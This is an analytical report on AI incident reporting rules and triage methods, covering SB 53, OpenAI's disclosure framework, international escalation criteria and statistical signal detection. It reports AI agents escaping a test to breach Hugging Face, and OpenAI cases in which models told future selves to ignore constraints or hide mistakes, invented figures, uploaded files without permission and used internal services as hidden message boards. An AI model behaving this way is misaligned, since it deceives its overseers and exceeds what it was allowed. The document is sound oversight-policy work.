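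Wiener is probably right. The agents acted on their own and the controls failed, so the only dispute would have been whether the event was evidence of greater risk. That dispute would have been substantive, because the investigators and the security experts interpreted the same events so differently.

Amendments in 2026 replaced most of New York's text with language close to California's, including the definition of a critical safety incident. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The duties are scheduled to start on 1 January 2027, so they did not apply in July. A similar breach next year would raise the same question in New York about the fourth kind of incident as this one did in California.

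A new state office called DIGIT will monitor incidents and enforce the act. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object that the act uses training cost to decide which models it covers. Cheaper models can also run dangerous agents, and the developer of a freely downloadable model may never learn what it did. Matias and Zhang would judge risk by how autonomous a system is, what tools it has and where people use it. OWASP's score for agents uses some of the same factors, but nobody has yet shown that raters apply those factors consistently.

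### For and against counting only harm

Harm-based thresholds are easier to agree on and produce fewer reports. People can usually agree on whether somebody died, but they are likely to disagree about "increased risk", as raters do whenever they score potential harm. If OpenAI, Anthropic and others really have tens of thousands of incidents under investigation, a state office that received all of them would need its own triage scheme and could lose the few serious reports among the rest.

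Some of the legal terms are clear, such as "death," though "serious harm to property" isn't, and the wiki report shows that even a large company with good lawyers may file when it doesn't have to. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. When the threshold is high and the developer decides whether an event meets it, a low number of reports can mean that few qualifying events occurred or that developers didn't report them to the state.

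Whether an incident meets a threshold based on harm also depends on luck, as it did under England's old rule for hospital investigations. The same agents with the same access could have damaged Hugging Face's public models. The incident might then have been reportable in both the EU and California, even though people could have learned almost the same things about the agents from it.

Harm is a sensible starting point for a reporting threshold if a regulator wants to compensate victims or punish companies. But *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. The threshold failed an important test of that purpose because it excluded one of the best-documented cases of agents escaping control. The state learned about the case from public disclosures instead.

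GovAI makes a broader version of this criticism. It points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that agents had broken into, and voluntary statements by developers. It recommends that lawmakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
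4. require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something
5. specify what data developers must keep
6. try out "safe harbor" arrangements, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly
7. make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry

The Hugging Face case supports most of these. For example, Hugging Face didn't know for several days whose agents had attacked it. The third and seventh would also have mattered in the EU, where OpenAI did notify the authorities, but the rules don't require an outside investigation or provide for routinely sharing the lessons with other developers.

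The first recommendation is the most difficult because AI companies carry out huge numbers of test runs, and a loose definition of "near miss" could make a large share of them reportable. The third has a related problem, since deciding which near misses are "sufficiently serious" still requires someone to rate their potential harm. Regulators could reduce the load by asking for a prompt report only when an agent has got outside its permitted environment, and for periodic counts of everything else. This rule would have required prompt reports of the Hugging Face breach and the wiki, but not a separate report for every agent that tried to cheat on a test.

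### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published its own framework for disclosing misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend. Under the framework, OpenAI selects cases mainly for what they reveal, such as a new mechanism of misalignment, rather than for how much harm they did. OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when a case's significance is uncertain.

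The first six cases would all fall below the harm-based thresholds:

- An unreleased model wrote notes telling its future self to ignore its normal constraints.
- Another model's notes told it to conceal mistakes.
- A model searched the internet for exposed credentials, then invented earnings figures that it couldn't find.
- Models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user, in one case to create a source they could cite.
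- Agents in separate training runs used an internal service as a message board.
- Agents that had instructions to use only local files shared a workbook through public websites.

None of these did much known harm, but the fifth is the behaviour that preceded the Hugging Face attack. A scheme that includes a check for new mechanisms could have flagged it in May, when its harm rating would have been close to zero.

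Any employee can flag a possible case. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then review it and put it on one of three tracks:

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Longer, with no fixed target reported |

According to Fried and Sabin, the slowest track is generally for complex cases involving third parties. The Hugging Face breach would have been on this track. The most serious incidents therefore have the loosest timetable, although OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating. Security and legal obligations can delay any of the three tracks.

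OpenAI decides which incidents qualify for disclosure, though it says it wants to work with other developers, researchers and regulators on more objective criteria. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leadership, but not to anyone outside the company. The appeal may still have some effect in practice, because employees who know about a case can also talk to journalists, and Reuters had published the wiki story first. Forlini (2026) notes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the framework is voluntary, so the company can still keep cases to itself.

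Choosing cases for what they reveal can miss a familiar type of misbehaviour becoming more common, because another example of it reveals little. England's hospitals face the same problem now that they investigate what they don't yet understand. The six reports give only incomplete figures. OpenAI counted 27 cases of the first model's notes but said only that the second model wrote its notes "many" times. Without totals and the number of runs, nobody outside the company can calculate a rate. A company could solve this by publishing regular counts alongside the individual reports.

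### The US government's steps in October 2026

The federal government had no rule for reporting these incidents when the breach happened. In early October, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI developers to immediately report incidents with their models and remedy any harm. (The administration uses "super intelligence" for advanced AI.) At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process for companies, according to Hoefer. No severity threshold for that process seems to be public yet.

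NIST, NSA and CISA published their guidance the next day. It lists ten voluntary practices, from preparation to reporting. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The guidance sets no legal threshold, but the breach clearly meets its definition of a control incident, because the agents took significant actions that nobody had instructed and these compromised OpenAI's controls. OpenAI had told the agents to hack the test's own targets, not other companies.

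The takeover of OpenAI's internal service, which staff found on 5 July, was probably a control incident too, because the definition doesn't require harm to an outsider. If OpenAI had been following this guidance, it would have had reason to consider notifying the government six days before the agents compromised Hugging Face. It had no such reason under the California and EU definitions.

The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example through prompt injection. Separating a model that misbehaves by itself from one that somebody has misused is useful for research. But it could delay triage, because investigators may not know for days which of the two they are dealing with, and the harm may be the same either way. The task force's demand covers both cases. NIST also plans to update its general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents, according to its bulletin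 *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

Hoefer raises a problem that applies to all of these rules, which is that a good incident report records what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to know, including what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. A company that expects a lawsuit may therefore report late or write as little as it can. GovAI's safe harbor and the EU code's clause about admissions are meant to address this. Neither would necessarily stop a court from using the facts in a report, and complete protection would be hard to justify to people harmed by an incident.

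Even a strict deadline starts only when the company notices something. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about its model's false tip in early October, soon after detecting it, but the police still complained about a delay of roughly two months. Almost all of that delay came before any of these deadlines would have started. Its length depended on how well the company could see what its agents were doing, which depended partly on how it had designed the system.

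## Escalation gates and harms that accumulate: a test on ten incidents

The EU and California thresholds mostly depend on confirmed harm, and they treat each incident separately. Gomez and colleagues tried to design criteria that avoid both problems. The criteria are meant for deciding when an AI incident in one country needs an international response, but a company or a national regulator could use them to triage its own incidents. They started with 27 candidates drawn from AI law, incident databases and older fields such as health and finance, and kept eight.

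An assessor works through the method's criteria in order until one settles the outcome, without calculating a score. "Escalate" means starting an international response, "alert" means warning other countries or offering help, and "discard" means taking no international action.

### The eight criteria in order

| Criterion | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did an AI system help cause the incident? | Go on | Discard |
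| 2 | Is the system in scope? | Go on | Discard |
| 3 | Has one of three especially dangerous events happened? | Escalate | Go on |
| 4 | Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? | Assess them together from here on | Assess it alone |
| 5 | Has any kind of harm reached level 4 or 5 on MIT's severity scale? | Escalate | Go on |
| 6 | Does the harm cross borders, or need another country's help to contain? | Escalate, or alert in milder cases | Go on |
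| 7 | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Escalate | Go on |
| 8 | Was this a near miss that could have reached level 4 or 5, with a fault that other systems may share? | Alert | Discard |

An assessor who is unsure about the first criterion keeps the incident and looks for more evidence.

Criteria 3, 5, 6 and 7 are escalation gates, so moderate ratings on other criteria can't outweigh an extreme rating on one of them, as they could in a weighted average. But the gates don't rank the incidents that pass them.

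### Triggers that don't wait for harm

The third criterion comes from public health. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS or human influenza caused by a new subtype. Even a single mild case must be reported, because containment is easiest before many people have died.

Gomez and colleagues propose three events that should trigger escalation in the same way:

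- An AI system gives someone expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone steals the weights of a model that would make serious misuse much easier, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained.
- A developer can't confirm that it is able to correct or shut down an AI system or a network of agents.

In each case there is little time to act, severe and permanent harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the harm. For example, a developer may know that a thief has copied its model but not what the thief does with it. California's act makes such a theft reportable only if it leads to death or injury, which the developer may never hear about.

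Applying the triggers still requires judgment. OpenAI didn't notice while its agents were breaking into Hugging Face, though it could presumably have stopped the test if it had. If the third trigger covers a developer that doesn't know it needs to intervene, the breach would have escalated at once. Otherwise, it might well have remained an alert because the harm was limited.

An always-notify list also has to stay short. The WHO's list works partly because its diseases are rare, so a notification gets attention. If agents escaped their developers' control every week, the automatic notifications would themselves need triage.

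### Clustering reports with the same cause

The fourth criterion adapts a rule for banks and other financial firms in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Firms must add together computer failures with the same root cause over a rolling six months, then compare the total with the thresholds for a major incident. One threshold is a cost of more than €100,000. Five outages that cost €30,000 each would individually fall below it, but if the same faulty update caused them all within six months, their total cost of €150,000 would exceed it.

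For AI, Gomez and colleagues use three kinds of shared cause, each with its own time window:

| Shared cause | Example | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Two products use the same faulty model | About 30 days |
| Contextual | Different companion chatbots draw users into the same kind of dependence | About 60 days |
| Capability | Models from different companies all flatter their users | About 90 days |

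The cause an assessor chooses can determine whether reports form a cluster. Suppose a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users leads to one serious report every 40 days. An assessor who attributes the reports to that particular model uses the 30-day window and never finds a match. Another assessor attributes them to a tendency that many models share, uses the 90-day window and groups them. DORA's six-month window would group them in either case.

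Short windows also work badly for slow investigations. Investigators linked some of the incidents in a Russian influence campaign only months or years after they happened, and the framework has no way to reopen a window. The incidents also shared a culprit instead of a system, and none of the three kinds of cause covers a shared culprit.

Most companies, working alone, could use only the technical category. Someone has to collect reports from several companies to see that their models have the same fault, and no organisation currently does this on the necessary scale.

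### Five escalated, two alerts, three discarded

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten real incidents:

| Incident | Outcome | Deciding criterion |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate | 5 |
| Grok makes sexualised deepfakes of real people | Escalate | 6 |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, leaves its database exposed | Alert | 8 |
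| Chatbots contribute to psychological harm | Escalate | 6 |
| An agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its code | Alert | 8 |
| Indian police disrupt an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role is unknown | Discard | 1 |
| Israel's military reportedly uses AI to select targets | Discard | 2 |
| OpenAI doesn't warn police about a user who later commits a school shooting | Discard | 1 |
| Russian military intelligence runs an influence campaign with AI-written articles | Escalate | 4, 6 and 7 together |
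| Pro-Kremlin websites plant disinformation for AI models to train on | Escalate | 4, 6 and 7 together |

Two of the three discards don't follow the criteria as written. The assessors discarded the military case because of its domain, but the description of criterion 2 lists no excluded domains. They estimated that the case would otherwise have a severity of 5, the highest in the test. They also discarded the ricin case, where nobody knew whether the suspect had used AI. Under criterion 1, assessors should keep such cases while they look for evidence. Applying the criteria strictly would give six escalations, two alerts, one discard and one case on hold.

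### The Grok deepfakes

In January 2026, thousands of users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people who had not consented. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 images an hour. At five minutes per image, it would have taken about 560 people working without a break to rate them as they appeared. Nearly 10 per cent of the content that the research group AI Forensics recovered depicted minors.

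The assessors therefore treated the images as a single cluster. Even so, it reached only level 3 for harmful content, rights and privacy. There were three reasons:

- Level 4 on the scale mostly describes tangible harms, such as deaths or large financial losses. The version they used had no category for distress or humiliation.
- The assessors rated each category separately, so several 3s never add up to a 4.
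- The scale has no adjustment for victims who are children.

MIT's newer categories for psychological harm and child sexual exploitation might change the first and third of these. Gomez and colleagues also recommend raising the severity when an incident affects vulnerable people. Some developers already estimate users' ages and flag signs of mental illness, so they have some of the information needed to do this.

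The deepfake case was still escalated because regulators in 12 jurisdictions had opened investigations, which met the cross-border criterion. The paper is inconsistent about this. One passage attributes the escalation to the severity criterion, and another puts the combined harm at level 4 or 5.

A later gate is useful for catching incidents that an earlier one misses, but criterion 6 is very broad as written. It escalates any incident with confirmed harm in two jurisdictions, however minor the harm. A chatbot that misstates a shop's refund terms to customers in France and Belgium would qualify for an international response. Requiring a severity of at least 3 would exclude that case and still escalate the deepfakes.

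### The exposed Moltbook database

Also in January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz got into Moltbook's database in under three minutes. They found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords for software. An attacker could have used the tokens to impersonate agents, including some with permission to handle money. Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing from Wiz.

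The assessors rated the realised harm at 2 or 3 and the potential harm at 4 or 5. Only the last criterion covers potential harm of this kind, and it can trigger at most an alert. That seems right for a fault that its owner has already fixed, since warning other platforms is more useful than an emergency response.

However, the result depends on facts that only Moltbook has. Its access logs might show whether somebody else found the database before Wiz did. The incident escalated in a variant where thieves used the tokens to move money. The assessors also answered "no" to the question about borders, although the 35,000 email addresses probably belong to people in more than one country. A stricter assessor could have counted the leak itself as harm to those people and escalated the incident.

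### Psychological harm from chatbots

The fourth case is a set of reports rather than a single event. Chatbots from several companies had reportedly reinforced users' delusions or deepened their distress, and some of these episodes reportedly ended in hospital stays or deaths. The assessors grouped the reports by a shared capability, the chatbots' tendency to agree with users and reinforce their emotions.

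The main text again rates the case severity 3 in several categories. That fits the version of MIT's scale used in its expert survey, which keeps physical harm at level 3 until there are mass casualties. The paper's summary table gives the same case a 4 because of the deaths, the hospital stays and the number of users affected. With a 4, the case would have escalated at criterion 5, and the remaining criteria wouldn't have mattered.

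With a score of 3, the incident escalates less directly. Most of the confirmed cases came from the United States, so there was little direct evidence of harm in a second country. But criterion 6 also covers irreversible harm that is still spreading across borders. The assessors escalated the incident because people use the same chatbots all over the world and deaths are irreversible.

Both routes lead to the same outcome, but the disagreement between 3 and 4 occurs within one team's paper, about a single case. This suggests that separate teams would disagree too, though nobody has checked. The researchers wrote the criteria, chose the ten incidents to cover difficult types, and made all the judgments themselves, without independent raters or an agreed set of right answers. None of the ten was routine, so the test can't measure how many minor cases would escalate by mistake. It is much better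 evidence of where the criteria fail, which is mainly how Gomez and colleagues use it. They recommend exercises with policymakers and developers as a next step.

### A harm with no start or end

Gomez and colleagues call psychological harm from chatbots a standing condition, meaning a continuing harm spread over many people, with no clear start, end or single event.

The usual figure for its size comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), quoted in Raicu's *About chatbot psychosis*. Around 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week, and 0.01 per cent of messages, "indicate possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07 per cent is about 560,000 people a week.

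Gomez and colleagues say roughly the same number also covers suicidal thoughts and, in places, emotional dependence, but OpenAI counted those separately. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, about 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the same share showed signs of emotional dependence, which is about 1.2 million people in each group. The groups overlap, so the total is between 1.2 million and 3 million.

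These figures are based on signs in what users wrote, not on evidence that ChatGPT harmed them. Some of those users would have been ill without a chatbot. Detecting something this rare also produces many false alarms. If a detector wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 healthy users, false alarms would make up 400,000 of the 560,000.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer figure for the same measure. Researchers at Anthropic have since analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential in fewer than 1 in 1,000, and moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that chatbots frequently reinforced the beliefs of delusional users. This supports the idea that chatbots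 can make delusions worse, but a study of people who are already delusional can't show how common the problem is.

Hospital data suggest AI psychosis is uncommon. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes cases at one large medical centre, 61 per cent of which involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. But hospital data cover only people who reach a hospital, and staff can identify these cases only if someone finds out about the patient's chatbot use.

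A team can score some failures within a standing condition like any other incident, because they have a cause and a fix. In October 2026, for example, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report about a safety feature that hadn't worked. It is harder to decide what to do about the background cases that continue when every feature works as designed.

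### Why the presence of harm is a poor trigger

Suppose a company escalates whenever any user shows signs of psychosis. With 560,000 such users a week, the trigger fires every week. Staff learn nothing new from it after the first time and will probably start to ignore it. If the company instead requires severe harm from a single conversation, the trigger may never fire, because most conversations contribute only a little harm. Neither trigger would detect a doubling in the number of affected users.

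Reading the conversations one by one doesn't solve this either. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team at OpenAI that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it reviews.

Gomez and colleagues suggest copying how financial firms handle fraud. A large bank loses some money to fraud every day, so it doesn't treat each loss as an emergency. It sets a limit on how far losses may rise above their usual level, and escalates when they pass that limit. A chatbot company could set its baseline at 0.07 per cent and its limit at 0.08 per cent. If a new model pushed the rate to 0.09 per cent, another 160,000 people a week would be showing signs, and the company would escalate.

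A company could notice this increase without checking every user. In a random sample of 1 million users, it would expect about 700 cases at the old rate, give or take about 26, so 900 would stand out. A sample of 10,000 would be too small, because the company would expect seven cases at the old rate and could easily see nine by chance.

This kind of trigger has its own weaknesses:

- It accepts the baseline as normal. If 0.07 per cent is already too high, a stable rate is still a serious problem, so the trigger should come with a separate limit on the absolute level of harm.
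- A baseline that moves with recent data hides slow change. A rate that rises by 2 per cent a month never looks abnormal compared with the month before, but it goes up by 27 per cent in a year.
- An average can hide a small group. If teenagers are 5 per cent of users and their rate doubles to 0.14 per cent, the overall rate rises only to 0.0735 per cent.
- A change in the detector looks the same as a change in users, so the company has to run the old and new detectors side by side for a while.

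Companies also use different categories. OpenAI counts users who show signs of illness, while Anthropic's researchers counted conversations that might distort someone's thinking, so the same limit can't apply to both. Until companies agree on definitions, each one in effect sets its own baseline for what counts as abnormal.

### Exposure-adjusted rates

Dividing the number of harmful conversations by exposure shows whether a chatbot has become more dangerous or is just reaching more people. Mengesha and colleagues do this for conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They count a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them:

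| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | 0.55 times |

Total harm rose while harm per conversation fell by almost half. If the share of harmful conversations had stayed at 60 per cent, there would have been 7.2 million of them in 2025 instead of 4 million. The researchers call this pattern "mitigating", one of four labels that combine the trend in exposure with the trend in harm per use. The label doesn't mean the problem is small or shrinking. A product team may care most about the rate, because it shows whether the chatbot is improving, while a crisis line would care more about the extra 1.6 million harmful conversations.

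The estimates depend on a long chain of assumptions. No company publishes the number of such conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated it from ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic to AI platforms, the share of its users who are American, and OpenAI's 0.15 per cent. They assumed that people use other chatbots in the same way. Google, whose Gemini was the second largest, had released no comparable figure by May 2026.

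They based the harmful share on OpenAI's own evaluations of its models, assuming that 60 per cent of replies fell short until July 2025, then 20 per cent, then 8 per cent from October. They multiplied these shares by the number of conversations to get the total harm, then divided that total by the number of conversations to get the rate. The fall in the rate therefore comes entirely from OpenAI's evaluations, and would disappear if those were wrong. The evaluations also used "challenging" conversations, so the true share of harmful replies may have been lower in both years.

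Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge most of this. After allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm and 1.5 in the exposure, they give a weight of 59 per cent to "mitigating", 32 per cent to "unclassifiable" and 10 per cent to "escalating", where both exposure and harm per use are growing. They also tried the method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams but couldn't classify either, partly because most failed attacks go unreported.

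Incident trends also depend on whether the rate is measured per user or per conversation. OpenAI's usage data in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) show that people use ChatGPT more often over time. If each user has twice as many conversations a week and the risk per conversation stays the same, more users will have at least one worrying conversation, so the rate per user will rise even though the rate per conversation does not. A company should probably track both, since the rate per user is closer to the number of people in trouble and the rate per conversation is more informative about the model.

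### Sequential tests on incoming reports

A regulator without usage data can still learn from who files reports. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares each group's share of the reports with its share of a system's users. If men under 30 are 10 per cent of users but file 40 per cent of the reports, they may be at higher risk.

The difficulty is checking this continually. An ordinary statistical test assumes one look at the data, and somebody who repeats it after every report will eventually get an alarm by chance. A sequential test allows for the repeated looks. One version works like a series of bets against the claim that the group isn't over-represented. The imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 for each group, and each report changes it:

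$$\text{new stake} = \text{old stake} \times [1 + \lambda(x - \beta\mu)]$$

Here *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, *μ* is the group's share of users, *β* is the amount of over-representation that would cause concern, and *λ* is the size of the bet, from 0 to 1. If the group is 10 per cent of users, concern starts at twice that share (*β* = 2), and *λ* is 1, then a report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.8 and any other report multiplies it by 0.8.

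If exactly 20 per cent of reports come from the group, the bet is fair, because 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning 1 into 290 is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups, an alarm at 290 therefore keeps the chance of any false alarm below 10 per cent, however often anyone looks. If half of the reports come from the group, the stake passes 290 after about 31 reports. (The real test adjusts the size of the bet as it goes.)

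Dai and colleagues ran three versions of the test on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from VAERS, the US database of possible vaccine side effects. The tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the version and the value of *β*. The 34th report had arrived by late February 2021 and the 111th by late April. That is fast, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. They suggest that early case studies could have given a real regulator the same clue.

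A group may be over-represented only because its members report harms more often. If they are up to *b* times as likely as average to report a given harm, a group over-represented by a factor of *β* has a true risk of at least *β*/*b* times the average. With *β* at 1.75 and *b* at 1.25, the risk is at least 1.4 times the average. With *b* at 2, this lower bound falls below 1, so the reports no longer establish that the group's risk is above average.

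In a second experiment, the researchers simulated complaints from people who were refused a mortgage. In one unlikely scenario, the applicants with the weakest finances complained most, and one version of the test flagged groups whose true risk was on average only 5 per cent above normal. In some harder settings, 40,000 reports weren't enough to flag any group.

For chatbots, the test could detect an increased risk to teenagers that the overall rate hides. If their risk doubles and everyone reports at the same rate, their share of reports rises from 5 to about 9.5 per cent. With *β* at 1.5, detecting that increase would probably take a couple of thousand reports. The company would also need to know how many of its users are teenagers, and some teenagers lie about their age.

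The same test would miss a new model that doubled the risk for everyone, because each group's share of the reports would stay the same. An exposure-adjusted rate would detect the increase, so the two methods complement each other.

### Signal detection in drug safety

Drug regulators have dealt with incomplete reports for decades, knowing that most side effects go unreported and that many reports are coincidences. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) points out that in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), no individual report is the event of concern. Many other reporting systems don't deliberately combine their reports, and these systems seem to have had little effect beyond the individual reports.

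A common method compares the mix of complaints about one drug with the mix for all others. The result is the proportional reporting ratio:

$$PRR = \frac{\text{share of this drug's reports that mention the side effect}}{\text{share of other drugs' reports that mention it}}$$

In 2001, Stephen Evans and two colleagues proposed treating a ratio of at least 2 as a signal worth investigating, if there are at least three cases and a statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation. The calculation uses no sales or usage figures, which makes it attractive for AI. These invented reports show how it would work for a chatbot:

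| | Reports about delusions | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| This chatbot | 60 | 1,000 | 6% |
| Other chatbots | 200 | 10,000 | 2% |

The ratio is 3, so the chatbot deserves a closer look. Under-reporting doesn't change the ratio if it affects every product and every kind of complaint equally. For example, if only a tenth of problems reach the database, every count is a tenth of what it should be, and the ratio is still 3.

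Under-reporting is rarely that uniform. If a newspaper runs a story about delusions and this chatbot, the number of such reports may triple in a week without any change in the harm. Unrelated complaints can also hide a signal. If an outage brings in 2,000 complaints about lost service, the 60 reports about delusions become 2 per cent of 3,000, and the ratio falls to 1. If every chatbot causes delusions equally often, the ratio is 1 from the start, however common the delusions are.

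Drug safety also has better reporters. Doctors, who can examine the patient, and manufacturers, who can check the batch, have to report some side effects of vaccines to VAERS. Nobody has a similar duty for most chatbots, and a person who believes that a chatbot has revealed a secret truth to them is unlikely to file a complaint about it. Most reports would have to come from relatives, doctors or the companies' own monitoring. If psychiatric wards routinely asked new patients about chatbot use, regulators would get a count that depended less on who chose to complain, but they would still need the number of users to calculate a rate.
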